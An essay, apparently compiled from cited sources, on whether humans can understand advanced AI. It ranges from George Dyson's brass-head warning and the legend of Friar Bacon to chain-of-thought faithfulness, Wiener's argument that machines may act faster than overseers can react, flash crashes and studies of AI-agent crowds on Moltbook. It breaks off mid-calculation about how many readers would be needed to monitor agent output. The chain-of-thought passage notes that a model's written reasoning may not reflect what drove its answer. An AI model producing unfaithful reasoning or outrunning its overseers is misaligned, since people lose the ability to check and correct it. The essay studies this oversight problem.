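# Whether people will be able to understand advanced AI: its time scale, its language and George Dyson's "brass head"

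## Dyson's warning and the legend of the brass head

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually want to know how it reached an answer, whether the answer is right and what the system will do next. Researchers disagree about how much of this people will be able to find out as AI grows more capable. George Dyson, a historian of technology, took a pessimistic view early, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history of the idea that machines might think. Dyson called it "presumptuous to assume" that AI will work "on a level, or a time scale, that we are able to comprehend". As people merge with their machines into a collective intelligence, he added, their own language and intelligence may be reduced to a subsidiary role "or left behind". He closed with an image from medieval legend, a talking head of brass, and wrote that when it speaks there is "no guarantee" that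 its language will be one "that we can understand".

Cohen (1998), in a review of *Darwin Among the Machines*, quotes the passage with the words "related to a subsidiary role", where "related" is probably a slip for "relegated".

### The book and its source

Dyson regards himself as a historian and distrusts forecasts. In Dyson (2000), *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a speech at Wake Forest University, he recalled that his publisher wanted the word "future" in his book's subtitle, but he refused because it was a history book. He looked for people in the past who had predicted the present and asked what else they might have got right. He concluded from them that intelligence is always collective, and that a new intelligence is evolving in the network of computers and their users.

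The main source is Samuel Butler, from whom Dyson took his title. Butler, later a well-known novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his pseudonymous letter "Darwin among the Machines", which applied Darwin's theory to engines and clocks. "The machines are gaining ground upon us," Butler wrote. The Wire's *thinking intelligently about machine intelligence* quotes his prediction that people would in time find themselves "the inferior race". The letter ended with a call to destroy the machines. An Ars Technica article excerpted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* suggests that the letter may be the first published argument for halting technology to keep machines from dominating humanity.

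Butler's fear in 1863 was about power. He wrote only later that people might fail to understand the machines, or even to notice what they were. In an 1865 passage that Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* quotes from Dyson's book, he imagined a mechanical life so unlike ours that only "a severe discipline" would let us think of it as life. In *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887), which Dyson also quotes, he complained that people grant intelligence only to what resembles them, as though intelligence in anything else meant "the power of being understood rather than of understanding". This complaint is much closer to the brass-head passage than anything in the 1863 letter that gave Dyson's book its name.

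Dyson drew support from the work of the twentieth-century mathematician Nils Barricelli. In book extracts published on the website Edge as *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, Dyson (1997) describes the experiments that Barricelli began in 1953 on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Barricelli filled 512 memory cells with random numbers, chosen by drawing playing cards, and wrote simple rules for how each number would copy itself to new cells depending on its neighbours. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together and repaired damage. Barricelli later argued that evolution should count as intelligent because it solves problems, and that denying this might be the kind of mistake that occurs "before two alien forms of intelligence become aware of one another". Dyson extended this to computers, arguing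 that we can't judge what many machines do together by the stupidity of any one of them.

Reviewers generally preferred the history to the thesis. Jonathan Weber, in the Los Angeles Times' *Evolutionary Idea*, admired the book as intellectual history but thought readers would judge its main argument as much by "personal turn of mind" as by the evidence. The reviewer in IEEE Micro's *Darwin Among the Machines, Bebop Bytes Back* (1997) called it deep but was unsure whether it had an identifiable thesis. Salon's reviewer found it "never clear" how routers and torrents of data would form a new intelligent species. The Independent's *Hypewatch* classed the book as "high-concept pop science".

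The warmest praise came from people with some stake in the story. In *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998), the biologist Lynn Margulis sided with Dyson and Butler against Darwin. Dyson relies heavily on the theory that complex cells arose from mergers of simpler ones, which Margulis had made respectable again. Paul Baran, an inventor of the packet switching that underlies the internet, praised the book's historical accuracy, according to a RAND email that Farber (1997) forwarded to a mailing list under the heading *Darwin Among the Machines*. Baran appears in the book himself, so he was well placed to judge the chapter that covers his work but less detached about the book as a whole.

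The philosopher Peter Suber made the most useful criticism in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*. He observed that Dyson's reflections on collective intelligence are brief, "sometimes oracular" and only loosely tied to the evidence around them, though he allowed that it might not yet be possible to argue for the thesis in detail. The sentences about the brass head fit that description because Dyson states a possibility without arguing for it. The support has to come from elsewhere, and most of the relevant evidence did not exist in 1997.

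### The brazen head

"Brazen head" is an older English phrase for a head of brass or bronze that answers questions. The monk William of Malmesbury included a story about one, "Of the Statue with a speaking Head", in *History of the Kings of England*, a chronicle he began in about 1125. In the story, Gerbert of Aurillac, the scholar who became Pope Sylvester II and was rumoured to be a sorcerer, casts the head with the help of astrology. It speaks only when spoken to, and it answers yes or no.

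Later writers credited other learned men with similar heads, including Robert Grosseteste, Albertus Magnus and, most famously, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon. The story already involved bad timing before it was told about Bacon. In one version, Grosseteste worked on the head for seven years and lost it through half a minute's neglect.

The fullest version of the legend is an anonymous prose romance, probably from the sixteenth century, reprinted in LEMDO's *The Famous History of Friar Bacon*. Bacon wants to build a brass wall around England, and believes he can do it if he makes a brass head speak and hears it when it does. He and another friar, Bungay, copy every internal part of a human head but cannot make the parts move. They force a devil to advise them. He tells them to use the continuous fumes of six herbs and says the head will speak within a month, though he does not know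 the hour. He warns that all their work will be lost if they do not hear the head before it has finished speaking. After three weeks without rest, they leave Bacon's servant, Miles, to keep watch.

The head says "Time is", and Miles decides that two words are not worth waking his master for. Half an hour later it says "Time was", and Miles makes up a mocking song. After another half hour it says "Time is past", falls down and breaks. Miles reports that it spoke "but to no purpose". Bacon answers that if Miles had called them at "Time is", they would have been made for ever.

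Robert Greene turned the episode into comedy in his play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* (about 1590). In the Queen's Men Editions modern text, Miles grumbles that a head with so fine a nose should "answer you with syllables". As the head speaks for the third time, a hand appears and smashes it with a hammer. Miles then wakes Bacon and counts out for him the seven words that seven years of study have produced.

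In both versions the head speaks plain English, and Miles hears every word and can repeat it all to his master. The friars fail because the message comes at an hour they could not foresee, soon stops being useful, and reaches a listener who does not see what he should do about it. The legend therefore supports the part of Dyson's warning about time, but the worry that the head might speak an unknown language is Dyson's own addition.

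Dyson still had good reason to choose the image. LaGrandeur (1999), in *The Talking Brass Head as a Symbol of Dangerous Knowledge*, treats the head on the Elizabethan stage as a symbol of knowledge that endangers whoever has it. An essay on AI in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* calls the head a better forerunner of the thinking machine than Talos, the metal giant of Greek myth, because the head answered questions while Talos guarded a coast.

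### Three claims in one passage

Dyson runs together three claims that could be true or false separately: one about level, one about time scale and one about language.

The claim about level is that the intelligence may belong to a whole of which people are only parts. Cohen compares a person to a neuron, which cannot grasp its role in a mind. A person may be equally unable to grasp a role in some larger mind. A more modest version of the claim, which needs no larger mind, is that a system may have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow enough of them to understand what it does. Barricelli's numbers are a small example. He had written every rule and could inspect every cell, yet parasitic numbers that he had not planned for overran his early experiments and halted evolution, and he had to change the rules to stop them.

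Electronic processes may finish before anyone notices them, while a process like evolution may be too slow for anyone to recognise as problem-solving. Dyson had both kinds of process in mind in 2000, when he argued that something may be intelligent even if it "doesn't speak English or operate at our time scale". A difference in speed is in one respect the mildest of the three obstacles, because people can record a fast process and study it later, although by then it is too late to intervene. Bacon, likewise, had no difficulty interpreting the head's first words once he heard of them.

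Dyson's book offers the beginnings of an argument about language. He thought that information spreading through a large system tends to take on increasingly economical forms, producing "a hierarchy of languages" whose upper levels the individual components cannot comprehend. Whether this happens in real machines is an empirical question. The claim also departs from the best-known test of machine intelligence. According to Harvard Magazine's *Language as a litmus test for AI* (2018), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine able to converse indistinguishably from a human could count as intelligent. A brass head with a language of its own would fail this test however clever it was. Cohen was surprised that Dyson hardly mentions the test, although he gives Turing a large part in the book.

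The words "no guarantee" make the warning very hard to refute and therefore weak, since almost no future event is guaranteed. A stronger version would have to specify how likely the failure of understanding is and what exactly would fail.

Events have gone against Dyson on one point. In the 2000 speech he had "grave doubts" that he would live to see a machine on a desk that could understand our jokes. Machines that converse in fluent English, including jokes, are now ordinary, and they learned to do so from human writing. Anyone defending the claim about language today has to accept that these machines speak English, as Greene's brass head did, and show either that their English may change or that the important part of their thinking takes place in some other form.

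### Four meanings of "comprehend"

Much of the disagreement about whether people can comprehend AI arises because "comprehend" can refer to at least four different abilities. A chess program is a useful example for distinguishing them.

A person may be able to read a program's output. Anyone who has learned chess notation, for example, can read "Nf3" as a knight moving to a particular square. It is harder to follow the reasoning, which means tracing the steps that led the program to the move. A strong program may examine millions of positions before it moves, and although each step is simple, nobody could go through them all.

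Predicting the behaviour is different again, and may succeed for the outcome but fail for the details. A weak player facing a strong program can confidently predict that it will win, but can't predict its next move. If he could predict every move, he would play as well as the program. Finally, a person may see why an answer is right. A grandmaster who studies the move afterwards may discover what makes it good, perhaps by reasoning that has little in common with the program's search.

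None of these abilities guarantees the others. Miles could read all seven words but had no idea what would follow them. Barricelli could follow any step of his experiments but could not predict where thousands of steps would lead. People predict the behaviour of dogs and lifts fairly well without following what goes on inside them. A mathematician can follow the reasoning of a proof line by line and still not see why the theorem is true.

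These abilities also matter to different people. An engineer who must decide whether to switch a system off needs above all to predict what it will do, while a scientist who wants to build on a machine's discovery needs to see why it is right. Dyson does not say which ability he expected people to lose, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

### How a language model produces its words

Most of that evidence now concerns language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A language model takes in a text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, often of around a hundred thousand entries. The program replaces each token with a row of numbers, commonly several thousand, and works only with numbers until the end of the computation.

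The rows of numbers pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the row at each position draw on the rows at earlier positions, so that the numbers for the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. A small network then transforms each row separately. These intermediate results are the model's activations, which it computes afresh for each text. The weights are the billions of numbers that fix how each layer combines its inputs. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same in ordinary use.

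After the last layer, the model converts the final row into one score for every token on its list, and the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

where *n* is the number of tokens on the list. Suppose the text so far is "Time is", and the list holds only the three tokens "money", "past" and "brass", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds.

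Developers first set the model's weights by training it to predict text. They feed it a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and after each guess they adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is why the model's output is in human languages. The training doesn't push the activations toward human language in the same way, so they can take any form that leads to good predictions.

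Many models work towards an answer in a text called a chain of thought before they give it. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Writing these steps helps the model compute the answer, because a single round passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can compute in it, and each written step gives later rounds an intermediate result to build on. People can also read the chain of thought, but the activations produce it just as they produce the answer, and nothing in the design ensures that the written steps report everything that influenced the result. Researchers call the degree to which they do so faithfulness. Legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, is a separate property, since a model could write a clear argument that had little to do with how it reached its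 answer.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after training on prediction. Developers set the model a task, let it make many attempts, score each attempt, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. On a mathematics problem the score might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the adjustment makes every token in those 4 more likely, including the tokens in their chains of thought. This reinforces verbal habits that happened to accompany a correct answer as well as the steps that led to it, although over many problems the useful steps should appear more consistently among the successes.

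This kind of score does not depend on whether a person can read the chain of thought. Training on prediction has already given the model a strong tendency to write like people, and developers can preserve it by subtracting points for unreadable text or penalising large departures from the earlier model. Without such measures, reinforcement learning favours whatever text tends to come before a correct answer, whether or not it is in good English.

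## Intelligence at the level of a whole network

Dyson's argument about level has to be pieced together from the reflections that close the chapters of *Darwin Among the Machines*. He argues that intelligence evolves in networks of simple parts without anyone designing it. People and their machines now form such a network, which may come to think as a whole. A person is to that network what a neuron is to a brain, and so can't grasp what the network is thinking.

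### How parts form a whole

The premise about evolution rests on the theory of cell mergers that Margulis revived. Dyson explains the advantage of mergers by comparing them to writing. Random combinations of letters almost never make a sentence, but random combinations of words do so much more often, and sentences combine into paragraphs more easily still. He thought software had grown in the same way, from single instructions to subroutines, programs and operating systems. In *CODE*, his dialogue with Brockman, he argued that no one could engineer Windows 95 from scratch, so programmers had to build it from pieces that already worked.

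Dyson answers the objection that people write software on purpose by saying that a program resembles a molecule of DNA more than it resembles an animal. Code needs computers and the people who run them to copy itself, just as DNA needs a cell, so its dependence on a host makes the comparison closer. The comparison explains how code could spread without being alive, but designers still choose most of the changes.

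Barricelli came closer to showing problem-solving without a designer. In experiments that began in 1959, he treated his self-copying numbers as moves in Tac-Tix, a game on a six-by-six board, and let the better players reproduce more. He estimated that they would need about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours of computing, to play better than a human beginner. They reached that standard briefly in 1963 on a large computer in Manchester but improved no further. Barricelli blamed limits on program size and machine time. Selection produced a little skill, but only because he supplied a score to select by. In the 2000 speech, Dyson suggested that money serves as the score on the internet, because code that earns money attracts funding and spreads.

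Dyson went back to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes for the idea that a society can think. The reviewer in IEEE Micro summarises *Leviathan* (1651) as saying that people and their institutions give rise to a group intelligence much as organs give rise to a person. Suber lists other collectives in Dyson's book that solve problems beyond their members, including free markets and networks of human calculators. The calculators are the clearest case, because a roomful of clerks who each do one piece of arithmetic and pass on the result can together solve an equation that none of them has seen. Dyson also counted people as working parts of the new network, and told Salon that it wouldn't function "for a minute" without them at their desks.

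Barricelli made the comparison with neurons, pointing out that a person can be intelligent although no single neuron is. This is correct, but it shows only that a network could be intelligent. Having many simple parts does not make something intelligent, since a heap of sand has them and is not.

### Processes too slow or too spread out to notice

Dyson was at least as interested in slowness as in speed, although discussions of his "time scale" usually focus on speed, and very fast systems such as automated trading do raise a problem of their own. A species may take a hundred thousand years to adapt to a colder climate, and each animal lives through only a tiny part of the change. A price may settle through millions of purchases in different cities, though no buyer is trying to settle it. If such processes amount to problem-solving, the individuals who carry them out would find it hard to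 notice.

Dyson told Arie Altena for *The Dark Digital Universe* (2013) that users of the Princeton computer worked on five problems that had similar mathematics but covered very different lengths of time. A bomb explosion took millionths of a second, a shock wave seconds to minutes, the weather hours to days, biological evolution hundreds of thousands of years, and the life of a star billions of years. When he plotted these times on a graph, the human attention span fell in the middle.

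The example is also evidence against his view. Dyson pointed out in the same interview that computers gave people access to time intervals they could not otherwise have reached. A simulation can run a century of climate in far less time, and he wanted more of this "slow calculation". A slow process is hard to notice unaided, but anyone who suspects it exists can keep records and compress them.

People may find it harder to notice that there is something to record. In *Emergences*, the computer designer Danny Hillis (2019) suspects that a higher level of intelligence is already forming and that people miss it because they expect AI to look like an artificial person. His examples are corporations and nation states, hybrids of people and technology that can outlive everyone in them. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, Dyson added that such organisations grow in lifespan as well as in size,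 which might help humanity plan ahead or produce "a dictator that lasts for a thousand years". The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that this is true of all of them, since some seem to have quite predictable lifespans however large they become.

### Control without a controller

In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) told a meeting of scientists that he cared about "wild AI" and had little interest in the domesticated kind that companies sell. By then he was describing the network as a kind of analog computer, and he believed that people were building analog computers on a huge scale without anyone organising the work.

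A digital computer manipulates separate symbols according to a program. An analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage, and its behaviour depends on how its parts connect. In *The Third Law*, an essay in the collection *Possible Minds*, Dyson (2019) compares two ways of finding the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width and halve the number, to the nearest unit, and the analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. He thinks large networks of digital machines behave like analog computers, because their behaviour depends on where and how often signals flow, as in a brain, and hardly at all on any single bit.

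His best example is a live traffic map. Cars report their position and speed, the map shows the jams, and drivers change route, so what began as a picture of the traffic now helps to steer it. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) makes the same point about search engines and social networks, and concludes that "No one is at the controls." This is true in the sense that nobody chooses the resulting traffic pattern, but a company still has a good deal of control because it writes the routing software and can alter it or switch it off.

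The scientists at the 2019 meeting attacked the word "analog". Hillis regarded the choice between analog and digital as an engineering decision about how to handle noise. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the matter in the 1940s. Shannon showed that a continuous signal with limited power and some noise can carry only a finite amount of information. In the standard case the limit is

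C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the range of frequencies available in hertz, and *S/N* the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Analog machines therefore have no limitless store of information that digital ones lack. Dyson conceded that he was "definitely making too much" of the distinction.

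One part of his argument is right, which is that a nervous system has no separate program that somebody could read to find out what it will do. This doesn't depend on continuous quantities, since it is already true of language models, which run on digital chips. Engineers can read the code that multiplies the numbers, but nobody wrote the weights as instructions.

### The complexity rule and its loophole

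*The Third Law* takes its title from a rule that Dyson sets beside two older ones. Ashby's law, named after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. If a machine can go wrong in ten ways and each needs a different correction, a controller with five corrections will sometimes fail. Dyson credits the second law to the mathematician John von Neumann. It is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so any formal account of what the system does will be more complicated than the system itself. The third law is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

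The two halves of this rule are logically the same claim. If complexity could be measured on a single scale, where *K* is the least that intelligent behaviour requires and *L* is the most that people can understand, the rule would be *L* < *K*. Dyson estimates neither, and *L* presumably rises as people get better instruments and theories.

Dyson's evidence comes mostly from brains, which until recently were the only things everyone agreed were intelligent. Nobody fully understands a brain, but people have studied neurons closely for little more than a century, so their failure so far is weak evidence that they will never succeed. Von Neumann's law doesn't prove that they will fail either. Even if the only complete model of a brain is the brain itself, understanding something seldom requires a complete model. Forecasters, for example, predict the weather several days ahead without tracking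 every molecule of air.

In a 2013 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Dyson gave a reason that applies to more than brains. He argued that nobody can predict what software will do by inspecting it, and that the only way to find out is to run it. This has a basis in Turing's 1936 proof that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop. Turing's proof also applies to programs with no intelligence, so it can't show that intelligence is what makes a system hard to understand.

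If imaginary machines are allowed, there is a counterexample to Dyson's rule. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would need only a few pages of code. Any competent programmer could understand it, and on an impossibly fast computer it would play perfectly. Dyson could fairly reply that no such computer will exist. Real systems have limited time and memory, so they need a large stock of stored detail instead of exhaustive search, and that detail keeps people from understanding them. The rule is therefore plausible as a generalisation about practical machines. Language models fit it well, since their basic design and training method take up far less space than their billions of weights, and people understand the method much better than they understand what the weights have come to do.

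Dyson thinks people could build a superhuman intelligence even if nobody can understand intelligence, so the rule is no reason for comfort. He calls this a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." Evolution built brains that way, and training now builds language models in much the same way. The loophole is far better supported than the rule, and it would still exist if the rule were false.

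Dyson is too quick to conclude that provably good AI is a myth and that people's relationship with true AI will be a matter of faith, because tests can provide evidence about a system that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, relying on experience and trials. Testing gives less assurance than a proof would, especially about situations that the tests left out.

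### Can a member understand the whole?

The neuron analogy has a more basic weakness. A neuron fails to understand the brain because it can't understand anything, not because it is part of the brain. A neuron in a laboratory dish would understand the brain no better. People, however, do study systems they belong to. Economists analyse the markets where they buy their food, and political scientists study the states that tax them.

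A defender of Dyson could answer that such knowledge is only knowledge in outline. Hillis uses Ashby's law in this way, arguing that no individual has enough possible responses to control a corporation or a state. He reports that heads of state constantly complain that people think leaders can solve problems they can't. But people can understand things they can't control, as astronomers understand eclipses without being able to prevent them.

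The traffic map suggests a better reply, which is that members of a network face a difficulty outsiders don't. Anything a member publishes about the whole network can change it. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two equally good roads, and a forecaster announces that the northern one will be empty. Most of the drivers then take it, so the forecast is wrong. Neither neurons nor astronomers have this problem. But if the forecaster predicts 500 cars on each road, no driver has a reason to switch, and the prediction can come true. Forecasters can also study how people respond to forecasts. Being inside the network therefore makes exact prediction harder, but it doesn't rule out general understanding.

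Hillis's examples pose a further problem for the claim, because if corporations are network minds, people seem to understand them fairly well. He describes their goals in plain English: gathering resources, lobbying governments and hiring useful researchers. Gopnik observed that such organisations date back at least to industrialisation, and asked what was new. Hillis answered that the same period had produced a system for passing symbols and policies around that no human mind could follow. He may be right, but people can still broadly predict what a company will do.

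### Looking for a network mind

In the 2019 talk, Dyson proposed that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. This test is unhelpful as evidence because an intelligent network that stayed silent and a network with no mind would both pass it.

According to IEEE Micro's reviewer, the educational researcher Mitchel Resnick holds that what looks like group purpose is only the result of many individuals following simple local rules. A group that works this way could still be intelligent, since neurons presumably follow local rules too. But if simple rules can produce apparent purpose, an orderly pattern is not enough to show that a network thinks. Better evidence would be a network that solved problems none of its members could solve, kept what it had learned as members came and went, and found new ways to reach the same result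 when the old one was blocked. Its members would also have to influence one another for the network to count as a whole.

Researchers can look for intelligence at the level of a whole network in a large population of AI agents, which are language models set up to act on their own. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for such agents, opened in January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote, and their human owners give them instructions. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents over the site's first eight months.

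In many respects the crowd resembled a human one. A few posts drew enormous numbers of comments while most drew hardly any, and interest in a post faded at roughly the rate that earlier researchers had measured on Twitter. But on Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments, while on Moltbook they grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. Even in long discussions, most replies stayed close to the original post, and the longest chain typically ran to three comments whatever the size of the discussion.

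None of this is much evidence of a mind. The sizes of cities and earthquakes follow similarly lopsided distributions. The agents run on models that learned from human writing, and the site copies Reddit's design, so some resemblance to Reddit was to be expected. It is also uncertain how far the agents acted on their own. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts and that the site had no way to verify whether an agent was autonomous.

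Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes "interaction without influence", in which agents ignored feedback and kept to the habits of their underlying model or initial instructions. The study found no lasting leaders and no shared memory, and when agents referred to influential figures, they often made them up. In *MoltNet* (2026), however, Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents through the first month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others. Even if Feng and colleagues are right, conformity is very different from collective problem-solving. Moltbook is also a weak test of Dyson's idea, because its agents had no common problem to solve.

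It is more informative as a test of whether people can understand a large network of machines. Nobody could read 19.6 million comments, but a team of three described the crowd's behaviour with statistical methods that other researchers had developed for human users. The team could not explain the shortage of upvotes in long discussions. They checked whether downvotes, the author's standing or the age of the post could account for it, and none of these did.

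## Machines that act faster than people can follow

The team that studied Moltbook could take its time because nobody needed to stop the agents while they were posting. In other settings, a late explanation is of little use. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that this delay in understanding could make people lose control of their machines. He was answering people who dismissed Samuel Butler's predictions because they believed that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it.

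Wiener conceded more to the optimists than Dyson later did. He allowed that people may in principle understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later". But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task, perhaps by years or generations. He compared them to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to seeing it. Existing programs that played draughts and adjusted their strategy by studying past games gave him a small example. After 10 to 20 hours of training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, using a balance of priorities that the programmer had not chosen.

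An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. In another of his examples, a factory set to maximise production makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

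Nothing in the bottle factory happens quickly by the standards of a computer. What matters is how long people take to respond compared with how long the damage takes. Counting from the moment something starts to go wrong, people can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

This condition doesn't require understanding, since a person can stop a machine without knowing what is wrong with it, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings. But someone who doesn't understand the machine may take much longer to notice a problem or decide what to do.

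### Speed superintelligence

Wiener's machines were faster than people only at narrow tasks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a minute spent waiting for a person to answer would seem like a week.

Bostrom thought such speeds possible because electronic parts are much faster than biological ones. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about 2 billion cycles, 10 million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals in an optical cable can approach the speed of light.

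These ratios compare components, and thinking does not speed up by the same factor. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, while a processor needs a great many cycles to do the arithmetic for one token of a language model's output. A model that writes 100 tokens a second spends ten milliseconds on each, long enough for a fast neuron to fire twice. Programs that make very simple decisions run much closer to the hardware's top speed, so the best evidence about speed comes from finance.

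### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent during a 36-minute episode, according to *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*. The official account, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, says that at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. Its target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

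This rule made the program sell faster whenever trading increased, even if the increase was a sign of panic. If the market traded 30,000 contracts in a minute, for instance, the program would then try to sell 2,700. If panic doubled the trading, it would try to sell 5,400.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trades in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still place or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

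The price of the futures fell for thirteen minutes, slowly enough for people to watch, but they had no explanation for it. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the CFTC, one of the two regulators that investigated, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The safeguard needed no explanation because it responded only to how far the price was about to move. Its designers already understood how falling prices can set off further sales, and they left the timing to a machine.

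But the pause applied only to the futures, and some shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

Suspicion fell on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In an early version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. In the published version, they report that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The selling program also followed its instructions, so the crash can be explained without any machine malfunctioning.

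### Price jumps that last less than 1.5 seconds

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for crashes and spikes in share prices that were too short for people to respond to. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day. Two that they show in detail lasted 25 milliseconds each.

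Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and react physically. The distribution of price-jump sizes seemed to change at similar durations. Jumps lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. As shorter events were added to the sample, this pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. The researchers concluded that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase".

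They explained the change with a model in which *N* traders, human or machine, each look at the last *m* price movements and follow a strategy for responding to them. The model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

With 160 traders and a memory of three movements, there are 16 strategies, so η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is 0.1. Each strategy has ten followers on average, who buy or sell together without having agreed to, and the price jumps. With a memory of ten movements, there are 2,048 strategies, η is about 13 and few traders use the same strategy. The typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders, *N*, when many share a strategy, and roughly with the square root of *N* when few do.

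Johnson and colleagues attributed the crowded case to machines, reasoning that a program that must act quickly can use very little history. That is plausible, but the model shows only that crowding can cause sudden jumps. Their price data did not identify the traders, and they accepted that choosing between explanations might require that information.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) challenged this account in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. They examined 5,529 crashes and spikes in the share prices of large American companies during 2007 and 2008. In 57 per cent of the crashes and 60 per cent of the spikes, a single order had moved the best available price by at least 0.5 per cent. An order can do this when few others are waiting. If sellers offer 500 shares at $100 and the next offer is at $101, an order to buy 600 shares moves the price by 1 per cent. The exchange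 may fill one large order from many small offers, so a single order can appear in the data as a rapid run of trades. A person could place such an order, but Braun and colleagues did not show that people had done so, and their data recorded times only to the nearest second.

Finer data supported their doubts. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used records accurate to a millisecond or better for 100 heavily traded shares, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 came on one day, when traders who had bet on falling prices were rushing to buy shares back. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, which suggests that orders had become scarce. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the events to these brief shortages, whether people or machines are trading. They cite an estimate that algorithms handled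 92 per cent of American share volume by 2019, yet the events looked much like those of 2007 and 2008. This is evidence against a special machine phase, though their data did not identify the traders either.

The criticism weakens the claim that machines cause the jumps, but even a jump that a person sets off is over before anyone else can react. People tolerate these jumps because the damage is usually small. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports that about a dozen still occurred every day, and that many people in the market had stopped tracking them.

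*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* also points out that each one directly affects a single share, not the wider market.

Better records do not always explain what happened. Investigators of the sudden swing in American government bond prices on 15 October 2014 had data on individual participants, but *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* quotes their conclusion that these data "did not reveal a clear, single cause". The obstacle was the number of traders reacting to one another, and replaying the events more slowly would not remove it.

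### More text than people can read

Researchers can summarise millions of trades with statistics, but someone has to read a language model's text to know what it means. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, which is about 75 English words. A person who reads 4 words a second would need almost 19 seconds for each second of output. For 1,000 such agents, the number of people who would have to be reading at any moment is

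1,000 × 75 / 4 = 18,750

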